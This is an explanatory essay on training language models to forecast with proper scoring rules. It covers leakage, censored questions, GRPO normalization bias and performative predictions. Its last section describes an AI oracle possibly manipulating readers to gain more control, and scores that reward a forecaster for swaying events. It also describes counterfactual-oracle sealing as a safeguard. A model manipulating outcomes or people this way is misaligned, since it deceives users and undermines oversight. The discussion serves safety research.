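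*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country would enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on later news may recall the answer, so a test on such questions understates the error it would make on new ones. Developers can avoid this by using events that happened after the model's training data ends. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events meet this condition. However, Qwen3 came out in spring 2025, after their last training forecast, so the safeguard depends on the stated end date of its data being accurate. Ye and colleagues have a stronger guarantee, because they used a model released on 28 July 2025 and began their forecasts on 1 August.

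Leaks in the evidence are harder to rule out. Turtel and colleagues discard articles with missing or ambiguous dates, and Ye and colleagues let their model search only stored copies of articles, because live web pages can change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) counts one kind of leak. It treats a prediction market's price as the correct answer, so a summary of the evidence that quotes the price reveals the answer. Of 1,024 summaries, one contained the exact price and seven contained figures close to it, or 0.8 per cent in total.

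A model that does its own research has more ways to come across the answer. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, apply several layers of filters to web searches, pages and financial data. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains the model to avoid using information from after the cutoff. Each claim in an answer carries a source date, a separate check tests whether the date is plausible, and the model loses reward for claims dated after the cutoff. This discourages the model from citing later evidence, but it could still remember an outcome and cite only older sources for its forecast.

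### What happens if some questions never resolve?

Suppose the developers collect 5,000 questions, but each has only a probability r of resolving, and they skip the rest. Let u be the change that a question would make to the model if it resolved. A skipped question changes nothing, so if chance alone decides which questions resolve, the average change is

r · E[u] + (1 − r) · 0 = r · E[u],

where E[u] is the average change when every question resolves. The two averages point in the same direction and are zero at the same place, so the best forecasts for the model to learn are the same. It just learns more slowly. If r is 0.1, each question moves the model a tenth as far on average.

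This is the same result as for a forecaster paid by lottery, except that the developers adjust the model instead of paying it. They can make each step ten times as large, just as a sponsor can multiply each payment by ten, but this doesn't recover the missing information. If they use 32 questions at a time, only about three will resolve, so each step will depend more on chance. They could wait for 32 resolved questions before each step, but would then need to collect ten times as many questions. If only 500 questions resolve and the developers train the model on them repeatedly, it may memorize the answers instead of learning to forecast.

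The calculation also depends on r being the same for both answers. If a question is five times as likely to resolve when the answer is yes as when it is no, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.921 when the evidence supports 0.7. Payment would push a human forecaster the same way. Developers don't usually choose questions at random. For example, Turtel and colleagues drop questions that the second model can't settle with high confidence, so the remaining questions may not be a random sample.

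### Does it matter which proper score they use?

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the true probability, but the rules differ in how much they penalize particular errors. Suppose one event has a 2 per cent chance and the model forecasts 5 per cent, while another has a 50 per cent chance and the model forecasts 53 per cent. Under the Brier rule, each error raises the average penalty by 0.0009. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error raises it almost seven times as much as the second. A model with limited training may therefore learn different things under the two rules.

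Turtel and colleagues compare five strictly proper rules in their later paper. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others, changing only the rule used as the reward. Three are the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules. The spherical rule divides p, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two come from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes probabilities near 0.5.

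| Reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. The original model already had some skill, because its penalty was lower than the penalty of about 0.204 for always forecasting 28.5 per cent, the share of test questions that resolved yes. The Brier reward lowered the original model's penalty by 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031).

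According to a statistical model in the paper, more than half of this gain came from correcting a systematic bias, and most of the rest came from using information better. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. So they partly learned how often such events happen, which will help on new questions only if the rate stays similar.

There is much less evidence about which rule is best, because the main comparison had only one training run per reward. In that comparison, the Brier reward had a slightly lower penalty than the logarithmic reward before rounding. When the researchers repeated both conditions with three runs each, the order reversed, with average penalties of 0.1662 for Brier and 0.1651 for logarithmic. The logarithmic reward also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 versus 0.066), but its worst run was less well calibrated than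 the best Brier run.

The logarithmic rule needs adjusting because its penalty for a confident mistake can be infinite. Turtel and colleagues limit forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. In their tests of the logarithmic rule, Ye and colleagues score the outcome that occurs as if the forecast had given it a probability of at least 0.001. As they point out, this version is no longer exactly proper. Someone who believes an event has a 99.95 per cent chance does best by reporting 100 per cent, because the penalty if it doesn't happen is the same either way. The gain is about 0.0005 points, so it matters little except for forecasts very close to 0 or 1.

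### One event, several forecasts

Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to revise its forecasts as news arrives, using 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. On each of several dates before an event resolved, the model could search news published by that date, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks.

A proper scoring rule can use one outcome to score forecasts made on several dates. The total reward is the sum of the scores for each date, so the best policy is to give the probability that the evidence supports on each date. But all the forecasts for an event share the same outcome, so these tasks contain much less independent evidence than 3,965 separate events would.

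The researchers tested the model on 230 events from the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and 343 from the FutureX benchmark, all from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two options. The Brier penalty in the table adds the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
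| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| After training on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| After training on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not trained by the researchers | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates instead of one reduced the penalty most for forecasts made long before an event resolved. The reduction was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs.

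To find out whether training had made GLM-4.5-Air better at finding evidence or at using it, Ye and colleagues gave the articles it found before and after training to several models that couldn't search for more. Every model did slightly better with the articles found after training, by between 0.011 and 0.016 points. Given identical articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air did better than the original by about 0.06 points, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. With no articles, it still did better by 0.035 points. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on reading the news, and may have come from learning how such questions usually resolve or from being less confident when it knew little.

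Afifi and colleagues also trained a model to do its own research, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and a reward based on the Brier score. They report a penalty of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for the larger Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. With 265 test questions, the 0.002 difference is too small to show which model is more accurate, but similar performance at a much lower cost is still useful.

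### How GRPO can shift the target

The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores so that questions with widely varying scores don't dominate the training. When the scores come from a proper scoring rule, this division can train the model to report the wrong probability.

We use the same four forecasts as before and again assume that 70 per cent of similar questions resolve yes. The last two columns show how strongly each version of the algorithm favours each forecast, averaged over yes and no outcomes.

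| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Subtracting the average score leaves 0.7, the honest forecast, as the best of the four. Also dividing by the standard deviation makes 0.9 the best and slightly discourages 0.7. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the answer is yes and 0.168 if it is no, because the Brier penalty grows faster the further a forecast is from the outcome. Dividing by these therefore gives differences in score after a yes about three times as much weight, relative to those after a no, as the Brier rule does.

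Ye and colleagues work out the general effect for any number of possible answers. Let q(k) be the probability that the evidence supports for answer k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores when k is the outcome. For a large group of answers based on the same evidence, the division moves the model towards

p(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] / Σ [q(j)/σ(j)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. GRPO also adds a small constant to each deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which this formula leaves out. Suppose q is 0.7 for yes, and the deviations are 0.2 after a yes and 0.4 after a no. The weights are 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the new target is 3.5/4.25, or about 0.82. The target stays at 0.7 only if the two deviations are equal.

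This is the formula for questions whose chance of resolving depends on the answer, with 1/σ(k) in place of r(k). Dividing by a deviation of 0.2 for a yes and 0.4 for a no has the same effect on the target as making a yes twice as likely to resolve as a no. A training set in which every question resolves can therefore produce the same bias as one with missing outcomes.

The deviations, however, change as the model learns. If a model's forecasts on a yes-or-no question cluster tightly around p, their scores vary p/(1 − p) times as much after a no as after a yes, under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule. The odds of the new target are then the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. When the true probability is 0.7 and the model says 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the model reaches 0.84, the target is about 0.93, and it keeps rising towards 1. If the true probability is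 below 0.5, the target falls towards 0 instead.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a very simple model on 10,000 artificial questions whose true probabilities they knew, allowing forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. With the division, the model learned to forecast 0.99 whenever the true probability was above 0.5 and 0.01 whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained a small language model on data from real experiments to predict whether changing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both cases, forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent about equally often with and without the division, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

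Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with GLM-4.5-Air. On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained model's Brier penalty was 0.731. Training with a Brier reward gave 0.673 without dividing by the deviation and 0.763 with the division. Some of that gap arose because the division led to more unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. With a logarithmic reward, both versions gave about as many unusable answers, but the penalties still differed, at 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. Dividing by the deviation therefore made the model worse than before training, even though the reward was based on a proper score.

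The formula is a limited guide to a whole training run because it assumes a large group of answers based on identical evidence, and a model that does its own research may base its answers on different articles. With more than two options, the division can also make forecasts less extreme or shift probability between particular options. The experiments still give developers a good reason to leave out the division when the reward is a proper score, as Turtel and colleagues did in both papers.

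### Rewarding confidence as well as correct answers

Many reasoning models train on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and receive one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. This reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or a confident mistake from an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can produce overconfidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the necessary passages. The trained model answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had given every answer 100 per cent confidence.

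Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence in its answer and to add a Brier score for that confidence to the reward. A correct answer still earns a point, so the reward has the same form as the payment, with an extra point for success, that gives a lone forecaster a reason to recommend the best action. The model chooses an answer instead of an action, and it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true chance that it is correct.

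The logarithmic score doesn't work this way because its penalty has no limit. Suppose the best available answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Giving it with honest confidence would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better to give the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score can work if the point for a correct answer is large enough compared with the score.

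On HotpotQA, adding the Brier score reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1 per cent. On six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, the average calibration error was 0.21 with the Brier score, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.40 before training.

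## Are the questions that have resolved by training time a fair sample?

Leaving unresolved questions out of training is harmless if they are a random sample of all the questions. But a question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve yes on any day, and usually can't resolve no until the deadline. If developers add each question to the training set as soon as it resolves, the set will contain too many yeses.

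### A year-long question after three months

Suppose developers write 1,000 questions about whether various events will happen within 12 months. Each event that hasn't happened yet has a 2 per cent chance of happening each month. Over the year, 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5 per cent, of the events will happen. After three months, about 59 questions have resolved, all of them to yes, and the other 941 are still open. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model trained on those 59 does best by answering 100 per cent.

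Developers usually collect questions over a longer period, so some will have reached their deadlines by training time. The table shows the average result if they open 100 such questions at the start of each month.

| Questions in the training set | Yes | No | Share resolving yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that have resolved after one year of collecting | 145 | 78 | 65% |
| All that have resolved after two years of collecting | 403 | 1,020 | 28% |
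| Only those open for at least 12 months, after two years | 280 | 1,020 | 21.5% |

A longer collection period brings the overall share of yes resolutions closer to the true share, but the newer questions are still a biased sample. Every question in the training set with a deadline after the collection date resolved yes, and a model can often identify these questions from their wording.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, demonstrated this with survival data, which record how long it takes for something to happen to each person. A record is censored if observation ended before the event happened. Kvamme and Borgan trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated records but left out each censored person from the time their observation ended. One network had no information about when each person's observation would end, and it overestimated the chance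 of the event throughout. Another, which had that information, was fairly accurate up to that time but then predicted a 100% chance that the event had happened.

A question can also resolve early as no. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had resolved early in this way. A model that knows when the developers collected the questions can answer these without forecasting.

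### Other ways the sample can become biased

Questions written from news reports also tend to resolve yes, because journalists report things that happened more often than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that another team had generated from the news. They balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing would be right half the time. Without reading any articles, the model got more than 80 per cent right, compared with 55 per cent on Metaculus questions and 59 per cent on Manifold questions. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

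Gaps in news coverage can also keep some outcomes out of the sample. After a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so a question generator is less likely to produce a question about its later revenue, which would be zero.

When questions come from prediction markets, the sample depends on what people want to bet on. In a 2024 question bank that Paleka and colleagues examined, 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions were about sports. This imbalance needn't favour yes or no answers, but it gives a model less practice on other subjects. Developers often drop markets with few traders, which removes many questions that resolve quickly.

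Dropping ambiguous questions favours whichever answer is easier to confirm. A signed treaty is easy to verify, but it may be hard to show that two governments never held secret talks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that about 4 per cent of its automatically generated questions would have to be annulled. If 27 per cent of the rest resolve yes, the share for the full set is between 26 and 30 per cent, so the effect on the overall rate is small. It could still be large for a subject where most of the questions are ambiguous.

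Keeping doubtful questions leads to wrong answers instead. FutureSearch's automatic system made 4 errors on 100 questions that an expert had also resolved. If the error rate were 4 per cent whether the true answer was yes or no, the best-scoring forecast on average for an event with a 2 per cent chance would be 5.8 per cent.

Favouring questions with short deadlines usually raises the share that resolve no. In the example, 21.5 per cent of the events happen within a year, but only 5.9 per cent within three months. Neither figure is biased if the question states its deadline. But a model could learn that most proposed events don't happen and wrongly apply this to questions with much longer deadlines.

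### What current datasets reveal

Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules on questions with deadlines between 7 and 90 days away. These deadlines were short enough that nearly all of them could pass before training began, which should keep early-resolution bias small. In the training set, 27.0 per cent of questions resolved yes, so the set isn't dominated by events that made the news because they happened.

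Turtel and colleagues excluded questions without a clear answer, so the 27 per cent rate of yes answers among the remaining questions may differ from the rate among all the questions. If they could settle 95 per cent of the questions whose true answer was yes but only 75 per cent of the others, the rate before exclusions would have been about 23 per cent. With those figures reversed, it would have been about 32 per cent. A good test score can't rule out either possibility, because the test questions went through the same process.

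Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 Polymarket events from a seven-month period. A question that still had a year to run could enter the sample only if it resolved early, which can bias the sample toward early resolutions. Sports results with fixed dates don't create this bias. Measuring it would require knowing how many events closed before their original deadlines and how many similar questions were still open.

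### Wait for the deadline or weight the answers

The simplest remedy is to train on a question only after its deadline has passed, even if its answer was known months earlier. For tests, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Kvamme and Borgan's version for survival data, the administrative Brier score, leaves out anyone whose planned observation period is too short, whether or not the event has happened to them. They prove that the true probabilities still get the best average score.

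They also tested their method on real data from a music streaming service, using 100,000 customers for training and another 100,000 for testing. They compared a model trained without the censored customers with one that accounted for censoring. A standard weighted Brier score favoured the first model at longer time horizons, but the administrative score favoured the second, so a biased test can reward a model for having the same bias.

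Requiring questions to have resolved before training reduces their number and limits how far ahead the model can practise forecasting. The forecast date should also come after the model's original training data end. If those data end six months before forecasting practice begins, no forecast a year ahead can meet both requirements. Paleka and colleagues point out that this gap has been shrinking as developers release models sooner after their training data end.

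Developers can instead keep the early answers and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of having resolved. In the example with one year of collecting, only the oldest twelfth of the questions could have resolved no, so each no gets a weight of 12. A yes in a question's first month could have come from any of the 12 groups, so its weight is 1. A yes in the seventh month could have come from only the six oldest groups, so its weight is 2. After weighting, the 145 yeses count as 258 and the 78 noes as 942, which gives the correct yes rate of 21.5 per cent.

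This works only if the model's inputs don't reveal how old a question is. If they do, the same weights teach it to answer 100 per cent for every question less than a year old, because all the resolved questions of that age resolved yes. For the oldest questions, it learns to answer about 6 per cent, because each no counts 12 times and most yeses count much less. The weights must reflect the chance of resolution given everything the inputs reveal. Once that includes the opening date, a no has either resolved for certain or had no chance of resolving, so the developers must again wait for the deadline.

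Statisticians have the same problem with survival data. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the weighted Brier score's failures to the difficulty of estimating the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that another version of the Brier score is proper if the weights are correct. Very large weights also let a few cases dominate the result. Kvamme and Borgan capped the weights at 100 in some tests, which makes the score more stable but introduces some bias.

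In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) found that a common weighted Brier score can become improper if the study ends before the event has happened to everyone. The score then favours forecasts that overstate the event's probability, especially at late dates and when many records are censored. Many forecasting questions concern events that may never happen, so developers should be careful about borrowing this score.

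Even after a question's deadline has passed, the choice of forecast dates can introduce bias. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, describes a test on 322 market questions, each with five forecast dates spread between the market's opening and its actual resolution. The system saw only the original closing date, so it didn't know when the question would resolve. But if an event happens in the second month, all five dates fall before then, while a question that resolves no has its dates spread over the whole period. If developers chose dates this way in the 12-month example, honest forecasts would average about 12 per cent, but 21.5 per cent of them would be for events that happened. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing dates from the original schedule and skipping any that fall after the question resolves.

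### Scoring what is known so far

The 941 open questions in the original example also provide evidence, because none of those events happened in the first three months. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score such questions. The forecaster gives a probability for each possible time of the event. The scorer then combines all the times after observation ended into a single outcome, "not yet", and applies an ordinary proper score. A forecaster who expects a 2 per cent chance each month would give "not yet" a probability of 94.1 per cent after three months. All 1,000 questions would count towards the score.

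The method is proper if, given what the forecaster knows, the length of the observation period is independent of when the event happens. In simulations, it ranked the true forecast first under several patterns of censoring, while some methods that calculated their weights from the forecast ranked a worse forecast first. To use this approach, developers would have to ask a model when an event will happen, or whether it will happen by each of a series of deadlines.

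The benchmark in Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, uses a different stand-in for the missing answer. Until a market question resolves, the researchers compare the model's forecast with the market's or forecasting site's latest crowd forecast from the day before. If m is that crowd forecast, the average Brier penalty for a report of p is

E[(p − m)²] = (p − E[m])² + Var(m),

so the model does best by predicting the average future crowd forecast. In the example, an accurate crowd after three months would be at 100 per cent on the 59 resolved questions and 16.6 per cent on the rest. The average is 21.5 per cent, which is the correct forecast for the full year. If the crowd underestimated the remaining risk and gave the open questions only 10 per cent, the model would learn to answer 15.3 per cent.

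A model can also do well by copying the crowd. Dominus (August 2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on resolved market questions without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Crowd forecasts are useful for checking progress, but training on them may not teach a model anything the crowd doesn't already know.

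### Questions that can't resolve in time

None of these remedies works for a 20-year forecast if the developers need the score this year. A "no" can't resolve until the 20 years are up, so its chance of resolving in time is zero, and they can't divide by zero. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their score can recover the true distribution only for times that the observation period has some chance of reaching. If observation always stops after three months, a forecaster can say anything about later dates without affecting the score.

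A decision market has the same problem with an action that the company never takes. The company can solve this by including the action in a lottery, but a lottery can't make a question about 2046 resolve sooner.

Developers then have to hope that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. It may not, even if the short forecasts are perfect. Suppose every event in one group has a 2 per cent chance of happening each month. In a second group, half the events have a 0.1 per cent chance each month and the other half have a 3.9 per cent chance. After three months, about 6 per cent of the events in each group have happened. After 20 years, 99 per cent of the first group and 61 per cent of the second have happened. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of event in the second group could give accurate three-month forecasts for both groups and still be badly wrong about the second group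 over 20 years.

There is little direct evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers over such long periods. Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short horizons may not predict success at longer ones, citing research on financial markets. Ye and colleagues found larger gains for earlier forecasts, but this is weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

ForecastBench may eventually provide better evidence. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, on questions generated from regularly updated data. The first three-year forecasts, from July 2024, will come due in 2027, and the ten-year ones in 2034. But these questions use a few fixed templates, such as whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than another. Good long-range temperature forecasts wouldn't show that a model can predict wars or new technologies.

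Market questions can also take a long time to resolve. Dominus reports that 57 of the 90 market questions given to human forecasters in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026. The 33 that remained open may well be harder or have longer deadlines.

### Do consistent forecasts tend to be accurate?

Researchers can check immediately whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that an event happens by 2046 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a logarithmic market. If a model gives an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite a 60 per cent chance, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01 points.

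To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, they used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles. The questions from the sites were due to resolve between May and August 2024 and did resolve in that period, which largely avoids early-resolution bias. The table shows the correlation across models between the average betting profit and the Brier penalty. A positive number means less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

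| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets, but some other rules were of little use. The researchers tested only a few models, and they note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The results therefore support using some consistency checks to compare models, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

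Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks. A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50 per cent to every question, so training on consistency alone could reward useless forecasts.

The researchers also published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Developers can already use the checks to compare models. Once the questions resolve, developers can find out whether the models that were more consistent in 2024 also made more accurate forecasts several years ahead.

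## What if the trained model's forecasts change the outcomes it is scored on?

A model that trains on past events can't change how they turned out, but people who read its forecasts of current events may act on them and make those events more or less likely. A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper that publishes a model's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast that a run is likely can help cause one.

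Forecasts in a decision market influence which question resolves, whereas a performative forecast influences the answer. The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts can't influence the answer. McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

### When the honest forecast gets the worst score

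Suppose that if a model reports a probability of p, the event's probability becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The event has a 20 per cent chance if the report is 0, and this rises linearly to 80 per cent if the report is 1. A report of p is therefore accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. A report that remains accurate after people have read it is called a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty.

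The expected Brier penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + [1 − f(p)]p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Report | Event's probability | Error in the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |

The honest report has the highest penalty. An event with an 80 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 per cent chance, and an accurate forecast of it would have a penalty of only 0.16. Reporting 1 makes the event more predictable, and the exaggeration adds only 0.04 to the penalty. The Brier rule therefore rewards the model for influencing events to make them more predictable, although the rule is strictly proper for events that the forecast doesn't affect.

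A much smaller influence can also distort the report. If reporting p makes the event's probability 0.7 + 0.2p, the honest report is 0.875, with an expected penalty of about 0.109. The report that minimizes the expected penalty is 1, which makes the true probability 0.9 and lowers the penalty to 0.1.

### How far the best report can be from an honest one

Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit change in the report. It is 0.6 in the first example and 0.2 in the second. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, the error in the best report is at most L times the report's distance from 0.5, and therefore at most L/2. This limit is 0.3 in the first example, where the error is 0.2, and 0.1 in the second, where the error is also 0.1.

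When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report's distance from it is at most L/(1 − L) times that report's distance from 0.5. This bound becomes too loose to be useful as L approaches 1.

Choosing a different proper score doesn't solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a form of influence under which some other report scores higher. They also show that if the function f is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal.

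If the sponsor knows a limit on L, it can design a score for yes-or-no questions that makes the best report as accurate as the sponsor wants. The proof uses a score whose general form has a slope that grows exponentially with the report. For example, with L = 0.6 and slope g′(p) = e^(60p), the error is at most 0.6/60 = 0.01. In the first example, the best report under this score is 0.525, and the event's true probability is then 0.515.

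But the penalty for a small misreport is then about 22,000 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. Training on such a score would push a model strongly to get some probabilities right and only very weakly to get others right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially in this way for every score with a comparable guarantee. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L.

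They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the Brier rule, using random linear functions for the forecast's influence. Over 948 runs, the best report had an average error of 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the five probabilities, and its average distance from the honest forecast was 0.15. Large errors therefore don't require a specially chosen example, but random functions are weak evidence of how strongly real forecasts affect real events.

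Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation. Chan describes a simple class of scores that prevents it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only particular forms of influence.

### Sealing a few forecasts at random

Scoring a random sample of published forecasts doesn't help, because the outcome still depends on the forecast even though the chance of being scored doesn't. If the developers score one in a hundred, the expected penalty in the first example is a hundredth of 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is still lowest at 0 and 1.

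In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. They were concerned that an oracle, their term for a powerful AI system that can only answer questions, might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. In their design, called the counterfactual oracle, the system answers first, and then a random draw decides whether to seal the answer. If the answer is sealed, nobody reads it, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise, the system receives a reward of zero and its task ends before anyone sees the answer.

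Let e be the chance of sealing, and let q₀ be the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast. The expected score is

e · [q₀ S(p, 1) + (1 − q₀) S(p, 0)].

The report p doesn't affect q₀, because a sealed forecast can't influence anybody. It doesn't affect e either, because the draw is random. So the best report under any strictly proper score is q₀. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this in terms of causes. The system's reward doesn't depend on what happens in the world where people read the answer, so the system gains nothing by influencing that world.

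The guarantee holds only if the system can't predict the draw or tamper with the scoring process. The sealed questions must also resolve. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the forecast is sealed.

### What a sealed forecast can't tell you

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually do read it. Suppose the event in the first example would have a 30 per cent chance if nobody saw a forecast. The model reports 0.3, and once people read this, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

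Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earned between 0 and 25 if the prediction stayed sealed. If it was published, each company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of whatever the network had predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. Training reduced the network's error on sealed predictions to zero. At that point, its published predictions were too low for every company except the one that earned nothing, because the others went on to earn 30 per cent more than it had predicted.

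The right forecast for a warning may be of what would happen if nobody read it. Engineers deciding whether to close a bridge, for example, need to know how likely it is to fail without the warning. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know the chance of a bank run after everyone has read the forecast.

Sealing also gives the developers few scored cases to train on. If they seal 1 per cent of 5,000 forecasts, they have only 50, and users go without answers to those questions. Sealing more provides more training data but makes the system less useful. The developers can also compare sealed cases with similar published ones to estimate how much the forecasts influence outcomes. But measuring the difference between 30 and 38 per cent takes a large sample. With 500 sealed forecasts, the standard error on the 30 per cent figure alone is about two percentage points.

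*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that gives users every answer instead of sealing some of them. The system chooses each answer using a model of a world in which nobody will read that answer, so the forecasts depend on how well the model describes a situation that may never occur.

The design can also fail if several systems answer the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the draw has sealed the first one's answer. The first would then be scored on what happens after people have read the second's forecast, and it might anticipate this.

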